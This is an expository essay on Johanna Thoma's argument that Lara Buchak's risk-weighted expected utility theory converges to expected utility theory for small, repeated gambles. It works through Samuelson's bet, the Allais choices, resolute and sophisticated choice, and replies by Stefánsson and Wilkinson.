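# Johanna Thoma's "Risk Aversion and the Long Run" and risk-weighted decision theory

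## Two accounts of risk aversion

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she does not know what her options will lead to. Critics of its standard form, expected utility theory, have long complained that it rules out sensible caution about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory to make room for that caution. In *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019), Johanna Thoma argues that Buchak's theory offers no true alternative to the standard one. She claims that a rational person who follows REU theory, and who plans over all the risky choices in her life together, will treat small gambles almost exactly as an expected utility maximizer would. If Thoma is right, such a person's behaviour will not show the caution Buchak set out to defend.

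### Risk aversion as concave utility

Thoma's conclusion concerns expected utility, which can differ from expected value. An option's expected value is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. Its expected utility is the same average taken over utilities, numbers that represent how much the agent wants each outcome. The two can differ because a person need not want things in proportion to how good they are. For example, a donor may accept that saving 200 lives is twice as good as saving 100 without wanting it twice as much.

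Someone is risk averse about money if she prefers a sure sum to a gamble that pays the same sum on average. Expected utility theory can represent this only with a concave utility function, on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Thoma gives an example in which utility is the square root of wealth. A woman with $100 considers a coin toss that wins her $200 or loses her $100. Accepting leaves her with either $300 or nothing, for an expected utility of ½√300 + ½√0, or about 8.66. Refusing leaves her with √100, which is 10. So she refuses, although the bet would bring her $50 on average. But with anything over $112.50 she would accept, and the richer she gets, the closer she comes to judging the bet by its average payoff.

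The coin toss comes from a lunch conversation that the economist Paul Samuelson recounts in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Samuelson offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One of them declined because he would "feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets, since he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), Matthew Rabin puts the chance of losing any money on them at 1 in 2,300.

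Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer cannot combine these two answers if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson explains why by working backwards from the last bet. Suppose the colleague has played 99 times. Whatever his running total, one more bet would lower his expected utility, so he does better with a package of 99 bets than with a package of 100. The same reasoning rules out the 99th bet, then the 98th, and eventually all of them.

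The condition about wealth matters because, as Samuelson warned, a long sequence might be acceptable to the colleague if he would accept single tosses once he was richer. But it is hard to believe that his attitude depends on his wealth in this way. Stefánsson suggests that readers who share the colleague's preferences ask themselves whether they would change their minds after paying another $20,000 off a mortgage.

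Concave utility also has trouble explaining why the colleague refuses the single bet. If he refuses it at every wealth level, the utility of an extra dollar must fall by at least half each time his wealth rises by $300. Rabin points out that such a person would also have to refuse a coin toss to lose $200 or win $20,000. His calibration theorem shows more generally that, for an expected utility maximizer, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. For instance, someone who always refuses a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

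Rabin explains everyday caution by loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses from one's current position more than one enjoys gains of the same size. This fits the colleague's reason for refusing one bet fairly well, but his reason for accepting a hundred concerns the package as a whole and how likely it is to turn out badly. Buchak wants a theory of rational choice to accommodate considerations of that kind.

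### Risk aversion as a way of weighing chances

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather guarantee himself something than risk getting nothing. Under expected utility theory, both must have concave utility functions. That seems correct for Alice, but it misdescribes what Bob cares about, since his caution has nothing to do with how much he values money.

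REU theory gives Bob's attitude a place of its own in the formula. Arrange an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Then:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here u(xᵢ) is the utility of an outcome, and pᵢ is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each successive improvement in utility, weighted according to the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function, r, turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

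A convex risk function, such as r(p) = p², makes the agent cautious. An improvement that she has a 50% chance of getting receives a weight of only 0.25, and one with a 10% chance receives 0.01. Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) illustrates the effect with a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a post at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of doing very well (6) and a 1% chance of doing amazingly well (7). Three agents who agree on these utilities and probabilities can still value the start-up differently. An expected utility maximizer values it at 4.01 and so narrowly prefers it to the stable job. An agent with r(p) = p² values it at 3.10 and clearly prefers the stable job. An agent with the concave function r(p) = √p, which favours the better outcomes, values the start-up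 at 4.88.

For Buchak, the risk function represents how a person pursues her aims when she cannot be sure of realizing all of them, and in particular how willing she is to give up a secure minimum for the chance of something better. Buchak denies that it represents a belief about how things will go or a desire for more or less risk. Thoma reports that Buchak places people on a scale between two virtues, prudence and venturesomeness, and the risk function marks where someone falls on it. The function should therefore describe a fairly stable trait that shows up across many different choices, and much of Thoma's criticism concerns whether it can.

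Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that Buchak's formula is formally identical to the "anticipated utility" that the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982 to describe how people choose. Buchak instead treated it as an account of rational choice. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, stresses that Buchak means it as a rival ideal and not as a model of human weakness.

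Buchak argues that the usual picture of means and ends has a gap. Utilities measure how much a person wants each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to bring it about. Neither determines whether she should prefer a guaranteed decent outcome to a chance of an excellent one. On expected utility theory, there is one right answer for everybody, which is to rank acts by their average utility, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks that rationality leaves the answer to the individual, much as it leaves her free to choose her ends. Rationality still limits the answer, because on REU theory raising the probability of a good outcome at the expense of a worse one never makes an option less attractive.

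Her best-known motivating case is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953:

| Choice | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| One | L1 | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| One | L2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| Two | L3 | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Two | L4 | $1 million for certain |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes gives both preferred options the higher expected utility. Preferring L1 requires that a 10% chance of $5 million plus a 1% chance of nothing contribute more utility than an 11% chance of $1 million, and preferring L4 requires the opposite.

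REU theory can accommodate both preferences, because losing a guarantee may matter more to a person than losing one percentage point from an already slim chance. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1, then with r(p) = p², both preferences follow when the utility of $5 million lies between 1.21 and 2.99. The preferences therefore depend on the utility function as well as the risk function. If utility were linear in money, $5 million would have a utility of 5, and the same agent would choose L3. Allais's prizes are also in the millions of dollars, whereas Thoma aims her argument at gambles more like Samuelson's.

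### The colleague's bets in REU theory

Thoma supposes that Samuelson's colleague values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². The worst outcome of a single bet is a loss of $100, and he has a 50% chance of doing $300 better. The bet's REU is −100 + (0.5)² × 300 = −25, so he refuses.

Two bets can leave him $200 down, $100 up or $400 up. He has a 75% chance of gaining at least $100 and a 25% chance of gaining $400. The REU is −200 + (0.75)² × 300 + (0.25)² × 300 = −12.5, so he refuses again. In Samuelson's account, the real colleague also said that he would not take two tosses. With three bets, the REU is positive.

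| Number of bets | Expected gain | Chance of an overall loss | REU | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | −25 | refuse |
| 2 | $100 | 25% | −12.5 | refuse |
| 3 | $150 | 12.5% | +9.375 | accept |
| 100 | $5,000 | about 0.04% | about +4,155 | accept |

Because utility is linear here, each score is also a sum of money: the colleague would be indifferent between the hundred bets and about $4,155 in cash. (Thoma prints $4,004.56, but the exact binomial sum is $4,154.77.)

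We can check these figures using the fact that, with this risk function, the REU of a gamble equals the average of the lower result from two independent plays. If one play has probability p of reaching some level, both plays reach it with probability p², which is the weight the risk function assigns. For the single bet, the lower result is a $200 win only if both plays win, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is a $100 loss. The average is 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100, which is again −25.

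The same device explains why the colleague finds longer series more attractive. With one bet, the lower of two results falls on average $75 short of the expected gain of $50. With a hundred bets, it falls about $845 short of an expected gain of $5,000. Wins and losses within a long series largely offset each other, so two runs of a hundred bets tend to end fairly close together, and the loss from keeping the worse one is small relative to the expected gain. Buchak proved a general theorem to this effect about repeated gambles.

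This agent also avoids the absurd refusal that Rabin derived. He declines a coin toss that risks $100 to win $200, but accepts one that risks $200 to win $20,000, which scores +4,850. That calculation takes the rest of his wealth as certain, however, and Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to non-expected utility theories in general.

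The colleague's scores also show that an REU maximizer rejects the step of Samuelson's proof that relies on a principle Stefánsson calls Event-Wise Dominance. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into events, such as the possible results of the first two tosses. If a person would prefer one option to another given each event, the principle requires her to prefer it before she knows which event will occur. Whatever the first two tosses bring him, the colleague would refuse a third toss on its own, since with linear utility it scores −25 at any level of wealth. Yet he ranks a package of three tosses above a package of two.

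Stefánsson argues that anyone who thinks the caution in Allais's choices can be rational already has reason to reject this principle, so Samuelson's proof begs the question against them. That seems right, and it leaves the colleague's two answers consistent, at least if he faces only one bet, which is the assumption behind the score of −25. Thoma's argument starts from the observation that everyone soon faces other bets.

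## Thoma's argument and the replies to its premises

Few people are offered a hundred bets at once, but everyone faces risky choices one after another. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma gives the example of getting to work. Cycling always takes the same time, while the train may make her late or leave her time for a coffee. At lunch, one restaurant is reliably bland, and another is equally likely to be great or unpleasant. Choosing the safe option seems reasonable each time.

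Suppose that taking the train instead of cycling has the same utilities as the colleague's coin toss, and that one day's result does not affect the next. A commuter with his risk function, r(p) = p², will cycle if she plans two journeys together, just as he refused two bets. If she plans three together, she will take the train every time. If she instead plans two journeys and one lunch together, and the risky restaurant offers the same utilities, she will take the train both times and eat at the risky restaurant. REU theory applies the risk function to a single scale of utility that covers everything she cares about, so any risky choice can affect any other.

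Expected utility theory avoids this problem for gambles that are independent in both probability and utility. The expected utility of a series of such gambles is the sum of their separate expected utilities, and grouping makes no difference. An REU maximizer needs to know which grouping to use, and Thoma's answer is that she should consider all her risky choices together. The argument has three premises:

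1. A rational REU maximizer chooses resolutely. She picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out.
2. She should choose as she would in her grand-world problem, which describes everything that could matter to her decision, including all the risky choices she has yet to make.
3. In that problem, her choices about small-stakes gambles are close to those of an expected utility maximizer.

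It follows that, for small stakes, a rational REU maximizer behaves approximately like an expected utility maximizer.

The third premise rests on Buchak's theorem that the average REU of a repeated gamble approaches its expected utility. People face many different gambles in life, but Thoma points out that the theorem also covers the bundle of risks in a typical day or month, which does recur. For mixed gambles in general, she writes only that "we can speculate", though Wilkinson has since proved a version of the claim for long enough series in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*. In an earlier critique, *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) note that by Buchak's own account, REU maximizers and expected utility maximizers make much the same choices in the grand-world problem, given some plausible assumptions.

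If the argument works, Samuelson's colleague was wrong to refuse the single bet. He considered it in isolation, although he was probably already accepting less favourable gambles every day by keeping retirement savings in shares. REU theory would also lose much of its point, because a person's risk function would make a noticeable difference only in hypothetical one-off choices, and expected utility theory would give nearly the same practical advice more simply.

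### Sticking to a plan

Suppose Samuelson offers his colleague one bet a day for a hundred days. A resolute colleague compares whole plans at the start. Accepting every bet scores about +4,155, so he adopts that plan and keeps to it, even on the last day, when refusing looks better if he considers only that day's bet.

A sophisticated colleague predicts his later choices and picks the best option now given those predictions. He reasons backwards from day 100, when he will face a single bet with a score of −25 and refuse it. That makes the bet on day 99 effectively the last, so he will refuse that one too, and by the same reasoning he will refuse every bet back to day 1. He foresees that he will end up with nothing, so he would pay up to about $4,155 for a contract that forced him to accept every bet.

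A resolute person gets the same series without paying, which is why several critics of expected utility theory defend resolute choice. Thoma names Edward McClennen, Mark Machina and, to some extent, Buchak. Resolute choice requires people to act against their preferences at the time, but Thoma replies that this can be a good means to their ends if, as Buchak holds, those ends are given by the utilities of outcomes alone. People also seem to manage it in practice, as when investors who could sell at any time hold on for the long-term return. Even if her argument applies only to resolute people, Thoma thinks it shows that resoluteness does not save the alternatives to expected utility theory from counterintuitive results.

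Her remaining reason would extend the argument to people who are not resolute. Backward induction needs a known last bet, but in life there is usually a chance that more bets will follow. Thoma concludes that if enough further bets are likely, sophisticated choice will recommend accepting. This does not seem to follow. If the colleague expects to accept the later bets, accepting today's makes sense as part of a long series. If he expects to refuse them, he is in effect facing a single bet and should refuse it. Either expectation would turn out to be correct, so an open-ended series removes the proof that he will refuse but does not show that he will accept. He has more reason to accept if his later choices will be risky whatever he does, a case that Wilkinson analyses.

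Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, rejects resoluteness altogether. He grants that the colleague should take later bets into account but denies that this will change what the colleague does. A person who intends today to accept tomorrow's bet must still choose tomorrow whether to accept it. Similarly, someone who orders a vegan meal for a conference dinner two weeks away can still eat something else at the dinner, though the order makes this awkward.

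Stefánsson therefore divides the colleague into a hundred successive selves, each of whom decides on one bet after learning how the earlier ones turned out. The last self prefers to refuse whatever the others have done, and by the same backward reasoning all the earlier ones refuse too. Stefánsson compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma with many players: each self does what he thinks best, and together they refuse a series that the first would gladly have accepted. With r(p) = p², only the last self strictly faces such a dilemma. The 99th would accept if he could count on the last to do so, since two bets score −12.5 and one scores −25. But the last self's certain refusal is enough to make all the earlier ones refuse.

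This reasoning depends on when the results arrive. Thoma says that a sophisticated colleague will refuse every bet whether he learns the results daily or only at the end. That is true if he treats each choice as if it were his first, as her definition requires. But he is still exposed to bets whose results he has not heard, and REU theory gives him reason to count them. With two bets pending, a third raises his score from −12.5 to +9.375, so he would accept it. If he faces three bets and learns nothing until the end, reasoning backwards from the last bet leads him to accept all three. Stefánsson treats a case like this as a choice between smaller and larger packages and sets it aside.

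A resolute colleague who learns the results daily can also consider plans that depend on them. With three bets, playing until he is ahead scores about 10.9, slightly more than the 9.375 for playing all three whatever the results. He still takes the first bet, since both plans begin with it.

Stefánsson thinks that the colleague can escape only by binding himself in advance or by turning the series into a single package. He argues that anyone who says the colleague should be resolute must say the same about separate people in a prisoner's dilemma, which few philosophers accept. He admits that he has not shown resolute choice to be irrational in general. The comparison is also doubtful because separate people usually have different aims, whereas the colleague's successive selves all want money for the same man and have the same attitude to risk.

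In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a 2015 reply to Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, Buchak connects each rule with a view of what a person is. Briggs had described an REU maximizer who prefers L1 to L2 in Allais's first choice. Before choosing, she can have a small bonus together with some information about the draw. She turns both down because she predicts that the information would lead her to choose L2. She ends up with L1 and no bonus, although she could have taken the bonus and still chosen L1.

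Buchak replies that if a person is a series of momentary selves, none of them ever has the option of L1 with the bonus, so none of them acts irrationally. If the person is instead a single agent who exists over time, she can choose the whole plan and should be resolute. Buchak does not decide between these views, although she says resolute choice may be the best option for those who think a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack. She thinks an REU theorist cannot combine sophisticated choice with the claim that norms of rationality apply to the person over time.

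One can therefore accept Buchak's theory and reject Thoma's first premise. But then nobody is answerable for the hundred refusals taken together, even though the colleague would have paid thousands of dollars to prevent them.

### How much to include in a decision

Nobody can consider everything that might bear on a choice, so people work with simplified, small-world problems. Thoma takes her standard for simplifying from the philosopher James Joyce. On this standard, the rationality of a choice depends partly on whether it is consistent within the simplified problem, and partly on whether the person has good reason to believe that she would choose the same way in the full, grand-world problem. The older debate about simplification concerned how finely to describe outcomes. Thoma extends the standard to later choices, because a resolute REU maximizer who leaves them out may choose differently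 than she would if she included them.

Under REU theory, simplifying a gamble can change its value even when there is only one choice to make. Thoma and Weisberg describe a gamble with equal chances of utility 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², its REU is 5/9. If we merge the two lower outcomes into one and value it at its own REU of 1/4, the total falls to 4/9. Under expected utility theory, the same kind of merger leaves the total unchanged.

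Buchak answers that some simplifications are safe. She borrows Briggs's example of a frozen yogurt that might be cursed. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so a person can assess the two groups separately. This reply does not help much with a small bet in a long life. Whether a person wins or loses today's bet, they could end up with almost any lifetime total, so the two groups of outcomes overlap.

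Thoma and Weisberg's main target is the Allais preferences. Someone guaranteed $1 million could still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible outcomes. The curves are centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and r(p) = p², the "safe" million (L4) has a risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of 0.887, and the gamble L3 has one of 0.900. The REU maximizer now takes the gamble. Since she still prefers L1 to L2, she chooses as an expected utility maximizer with these utilities would.

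More caution does not solve the problem, because it makes the agent prefer L2 to L1 before it makes her prefer L4 to L3. Thoma and Weisberg found no power function, r(p) = pˣ, that produces the usual preferences at a standard deviation of 0.2 or more. At 0.19, x must lie between 2.5 and 2.6. At 0.1, x can be anything from 2.05 to almost 2.9, but a spread that narrow is hard to believe, because it implies a probability of less than 10⁻²³ that a person who receives the million will end up worse off than she would have expected to be without it.

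Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, accepts that people should ultimately be solving the grand-world problem, and offers two defences. The first changes the shape of the curves. Buchak lowers the utility of $5 million to 1.3 and argues that a large prize makes the worst outcomes much less likely. The curve for a large prize should therefore bunch around a high value with a long tail of worse outcomes, while the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail of better ones. With r(p) = p², the Allais preferences then return for spreads of up to 0.17.

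In a rejoinder published online in 2019, Thoma and Weisberg point out that 0.17 is the skewed curve's scale parameter, not its standard deviation, which is about 0.106. The chance that a person with the million does no better than she would have expected without it is still only about one in three million. They also see no reason for the skew, since a million dollars makes the best outcomes more likely too.

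Buchak's other defence is that people take thought experiments at face value. Someone who considers Allais's choices imagines that $1 million is simply a good outcome, and reasons that taking it risks nothing. REU theory captures that reasoning. Buchak says that if real choices are more complicated, people who reason this way about them are misapplying that reasoning, but REU theory still accounts for something that expected utility theory leaves out.

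This defence also answers part of Thoma's *Ethics* article. If the colleague imagines a life that contains only one risky choice, he can consistently refuse the bet, and his preferences remain evidence against expected utility theory as an account of ideal rationality. But Thoma is mainly concerned with people who face other risks, and in their case Buchak's acceptance of the grand-world standard counts against her own position. Unless Buchak rejects resoluteness, she would have to say that a real colleague who refuses a real bet has misapplied sound reasoning. Thoma and Weisberg raise the same objection using the Allais paradox. People's answers to the thought experiment would be rational on Buchak's theory, but the same choices in real life would be mistaken, even though Buchak set out to defend ordinary decision-makers.

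A search found no direct reply by Buchak to the 2019 article. Her 2022 survey of the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, lists the article among works on inconsistency over time but does not discuss it. The main later response the search found is Wilkinson's, forthcoming in *Philosophical Quarterly*. Wilkinson defends risk aversion largely by looking for exceptions to the third premise, such as decisions with very high stakes.

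### Giving up a premise

Defenders of REU theory can avoid the conclusion by relaxing either of the first two premises, but Thoma argues that this would undermine the theory in a different way. If people are free to decide how far ahead to look, the colleague may accept all hundred bets by planning them together, refuse them all by taking them one at a time, or group them so that he accepts some and not others. A very cautious person might accept bets that a less cautious person refuses, because she plans further ahead. A similar problem arises if people are free to decide when to be resolute. Thoma concludes that the risk function would no longer guide action or describe a stable trait.

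That does not follow if the defender replaces resoluteness with another strict rule. A sophisticated colleague refuses every bet in a series of known length, whether he thinks about one bet or all hundred, and Stefánsson offers this as a direct answer to Thoma's worry about prediction. But his answer works only if the last bet is known and results come promptly, and many real series of choices don't meet both conditions.

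Freedom over framing also permits less than Thoma suggests. A person with linear utility and r(p) = p² might be offered a coin toss that risks $100. If the prize is $100 or less, she will refuse the toss however she groups it with other independent bets, because it adds risk without raising the average. If the prize is more than $300, she will accept it however she groups it. Her score for a gamble is, again, the average of the lower result from two plays. When she combines two bets, the lower of the two totals is never less than the sum of the bets' separate lower results. A toss with a prize above $300 has a positive score by itself, so it raises the score of any group she adds it to.

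Framing therefore matters only for prizes between $100 and $300. With r(p) = p³ the range extends to $700, which is consistent with the figures Thoma and Weisberg give for single bets. So the risk function does limit what a person may do, and a more cautious function lets her refuse bets with larger prizes.

This is only a partial defence, because the range from $100 to $300 is also where the two theories disagree about a single toss. An expected utility maximizer with linear utility accepts every toss in that range, and an REU maximizer who considers them one at a time refuses them all. Thoma's complaint therefore holds for exactly the bets that were supposed to distinguish Buchak's theory from expected utility theory.

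A defender could still treat a person's planning horizon as part of her character. Thoma allows that someone whose horizon and risk function were both steady would behave predictably. But the horizon would then explain much of what Buchak uses prudence to explain. The defender would also have to say why a short horizon is rational for someone who would prefer to take the bets if she looked further ahead. Even Wilkinson, who thinks that risk aversion persists in the long run, finds Thoma's case against a free choice of horizon compelling.

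## How many gambles it takes for risk aversion to fade

Buchak's repetition theorem, the main support for Thoma's third premise, is that the average REU of a gamble approaches the gamble's expected utility as the number of independent plays grows without limit. People make only finitely many choices, so the premise also depends on how quickly the average converges.

### The rate for repeated gambles

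With linear utility and r(p) = p², the REU of a series is the average of the lower result from two independent runs of it. The total of a long series roughly follows a bell curve, and the lower of two draws from a bell curve falls short of the mean by 1/√π standard deviations on average, or about 0.56. If each gamble has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, then n of them have a mean of nm and a standard deviation of s√n, so:

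REU ≈ nm − s√(n/π)

The expected gain grows in proportion to n, but the deduction for risk grows only with the square root of n. Samuelson's bet has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $150. For a hundred bets, the formula gives a value of $4,154, within a dollar or so of the exact figure. The average value per bet is about $41.50 over a hundred bets, $47.30 over a thousand and $49.15 over ten thousand. A person deciding whether to take one more bet needs to know how much it adds to the value of the series, and this amount approaches $50 faster than the average does. The hundredth bet adds about $46.

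A series has a positive score once n exceeds (s/m)²/π. For Samuelson's bet this threshold is 2.9, so the colleague accepts three bets but not two. The rule also applies to choices between a risky option and a certain one, if m is the difference between their expected values. Because the ratio is squared, a gamble with the same spread but a tenth of the advantage in expected value needs a hundred times as many plays. Risk aversion therefore fades much more slowly for gambles that barely beat the safe option than for bets as generous as Samuelson's.

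Risk aversion does not fade when two options have equal expected value. Wilkinson compares a certain benefit of 1 with a coin toss for 2 or nothing. A hundred certain benefits have a risk-weighted value of 100, while a hundred tosses have one of about 94.4. Wilkinson counts this as a lasting disagreement with expected value theory, but it does little to weaken Thoma's argument. An expected utility maximizer with linear utility is indifferent between the two options, so she may also choose the safe one.

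### Series of different gambles

Few people face the same gamble thousands of times, so Thoma also needs the result to hold for a mixture of different gambles. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao defends a principle of this kind, though his concerns expected moral value, not expected utility. Suppose a rational person faces a long series of choices, each between an option with a higher expected value and one with a lower expected value. Zhao holds that, under certain conditions, this person will prefer always taking the higher option to always taking the lower one.

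The gambles must be independent. No single decision may have stakes far larger than the rest, as a choice between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million would in an ordinary person's life. The advantage of the options with higher expected value must not shrink to zero while their risks stay the same. The person also must not be extraordinarily risk averse. For Zhao, this excludes anyone whose utility falls exponentially, or faster, as losses grow. One such utility function would lead a person to prefer losing $5 for certain to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

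Zhao relies on a theorem about expected utility maximizers, and says only briefly that REU theory would also support the principle. The principle compares only two plans, always choosing the higher option and always choosing the lower one. A plan that mixes the two might be better than either, so we cannot conclude from the principle alone that a particular risky option belongs in the best plan.

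Wilkinson proves that under REU theory with any continuous risk function, enough repetitions of the option with the higher expected value have a higher REU than the same number of repetitions of the other option (Theorem 2). He also proves that when a single choice comes before a long enough series of other gambles, the option with the higher expected value gives the higher REU (Theorem 4). He mostly assumes that utility is linear in value, in which case expected value and expected utility agree.

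The restriction to continuous risk functions matters. Suppose someone gives half the weight to a gamble's average result and half to its worst result, which corresponds to r(p) = p/2 for every probability below 1. She values one Samuelson bet at −25, as the colleague does. But the worst result of n bets is to lose them all, so she values the series at −25n and refuses it however many bets it contains. Wilkinson notes that Buchak does not rule out risk functions with jumps like this one.

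### One certain cure or a small chance of 101

Wilkinson's main example is a choice about how to donate $50. One charity will certainly cure one person of blindness. Another lobbies governments, with a 1% chance of curing 101 people and otherwise curing nobody. Lobbying has the higher expected value, at 1.01 cures, but for a donor with r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is only 101 × 0.01², or about 0.01.

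In the accepted manuscript of his 2022 *Philosophical Quarterly* article, Wilkinson writes that 11 repetitions are enough to reverse this donor's preference, but his stated formula does not give that result. The chance of at least one success in 11 attempts is about 10.5%, which receives a weight of 0.011. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, and its weight is negligible. Since each success is worth 101 cures, the series has an REU of about 1.1, compared with 11 for 11 certain cures. Wilkinson also gives the REU of 10,000 repetitions as about 10,100, but that is their expected value. Their REU is about 9,530, still less than the 10,000 for certain cures.

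The rule for repeated gambles puts the real crossover at about 321,000 repetitions. Lobbying has an advantage of 0.01 cures and a standard deviation of about 10.05. Dividing the standard deviation by the advantage gives 1,005, and squaring this and dividing by π gives the number of repetitions. At $50 each, the donor would have to give away about $16 million. With r(p) = p⁴, the manuscript gives 55 repetitions, but the correct number is about 1.07 million. For expected utility maximizers, Wilkinson correctly gives about 2,540 repetitions if utility is the square root of the number of cures, and about 5,060 if it is roughly logarithmic.

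The correction strengthens Wilkinson's reply to the long-run argument. He concedes that a moderately cautious donor who will face this choice many times should fund the lobbying, but argues that a more cautious donor should not. He adds that the extra caution is not really extreme, because people who face long series of choices need it to be even mildly cautious in each one. On the correct figures, he does not need to make that concession. A donor with r(p) = p² whose donations are the only risks she faces will choose the certain cure every time, for any realistic number of donations.

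Appealing to greater caution works less well for Samuelson's bet. As Wilkinson says, for any fixed number of bets, some risk function will favour refusal. But with a function of the form r(p) = pᵏ, the colleague would refuse a hundred bets only if k were more than 1,000. He would then give a weight of less than 0.0001 to an improvement he had a 99% chance of getting, which could hardly be called mild caution.

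Wilkinson also points to decisions with high stakes. Even if the colleague has a hundred ordinary bets pending, a coin toss that risks $100,000 to win $200,000 lowers his REU by about $24,600. This does not refute Thoma's premise, which is limited to small stakes, but Wilkinson objects to her inference that REU theory offers no real alternative to expected utility theory. Some of the most important decisions are large and rare, such as Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons or Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. Wilkinson thinks that disagreement about these is enough to make the theories distinct, just as nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantianism because they agree in most everyday cases. This seems right, although it means REU theory can explain little of the everyday caution that Thoma discusses.

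### Why spread matters more than number

The colleague's REU is again the average of the lower result from two independent runs of his life. If the two runs end thousands of dollars apart for other reasons, one more bet won't change which is lower, so it adds $50 on average to the lower result. The bet's risk counts against it only when the two runs would otherwise finish within $300 of each other. The more his results vary for other reasons, the less often this happens.

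Suppose the rest of his wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $300, independent of the bet. Taking the bet then adds about 50 − (√(300² + 150²) − 300)/√π, or roughly $30, to his REU. If he faced no other uncertainty, the bet would subtract $25. He accepts the bet once the standard deviation of the rest of his wealth reaches about $90.

Facing many other choices weakens the effect of risk aversion only if those choices produce this kind of spread. The donor should fund the lobbying even once if the total number of cures is already uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 2,850. Producing that much uncertainty would take about 8.1 million coin tosses, each yielding two cures or none, but a single source of uncertainty about how a disease will spread could be enough. Wilkinson sets aside all other sources of value to keep the example simple, but a donor who cares about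 everybody's sight, and not only about the cures she pays for, probably has reason to fund the lobbying.

For the same reason, Theorem 4 needs a stronger condition than Wilkinson gives it. He requires that each later gamble carry some risk and that their variances stay below some limit. Suppose the later gambles are coin tosses to win or lose $10, then $5, then $2.50, and so on. However many there are, they cannot change the colleague's wealth by more than $20, and adding Samuelson's bet to them lowers the colleague's REU by about $22. The total spread of the later gambles must therefore grow without limit, as it would with tosses of a fixed size.

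Wilkinson's proof in the manuscript has a related gap. It relies on the law of large numbers, which is about the average result per gamble, but one choice barely affects that average in a long series. The comparison of two runs fills this gap for r(p) = p².

Thoma suggests in a note to *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that diversification makes a lifetime of gambles less risky than the individual gambles in it. That is true of the average result per gamble. But the spread of the total result grows with every gamble, and this growing spread makes the next gamble acceptable.

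### Background risk that nobody chose

People also face background risks that do not come from their later choices, such as uncertainty about their health, their jobs and the value of their pensions. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, prove that enough background risk makes small favourable gambles worth taking on almost any theory of choice. Their result uses first-order stochastic dominance. Taking a bet dominates refusing it if taking it makes the person at least as likely to reach each level of wealth, and more likely to reach some level.

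Samuelson's bet shows how this can happen. For any target level of final wealth, winning lifts the person to the target or above if she would otherwise have finished up to $200 short of it, and losing drops her below it if she would otherwise have finished less than $100 above it. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the bet improves her chances of reaching the target whenever, without the bet, she is more likely to finish in the $200 below it than in the $100 above it. This holds for every target if the probability density of her background wealth never rises too steeply.

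The theorem makes "too steeply" precise. The background risk has a density g, and its "exponential size" is 1 divided by the highest value of g′/g, the proportional rate at which g rises. The riskiness of a gamble X is the positive number R for which the average of e^(−X/R) equals 1. If X has a positive expected value, taking it is dominant whenever R is no greater than the exponential size. For Samuelson's bet, R is about $208.

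The table gives a standard deviation of background wealth that is enough to make each coin toss dominant. The first three rows come from Mu and colleagues, and the last applies their theorem to Samuelson's bet. Laplace and logistic distributions have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The theorem does not apply to a full normal distribution, because its density rises too steeply far below the mean, so the last column assumes that wealth averages $100,000 and cannot fall below zero.

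| Coin toss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $10 or win $11 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| Lose $100 or win $110 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| Lose $1,000 or win $1,100 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |
| Lose $100 or win $200 | $294 | $377 | $4,563 |

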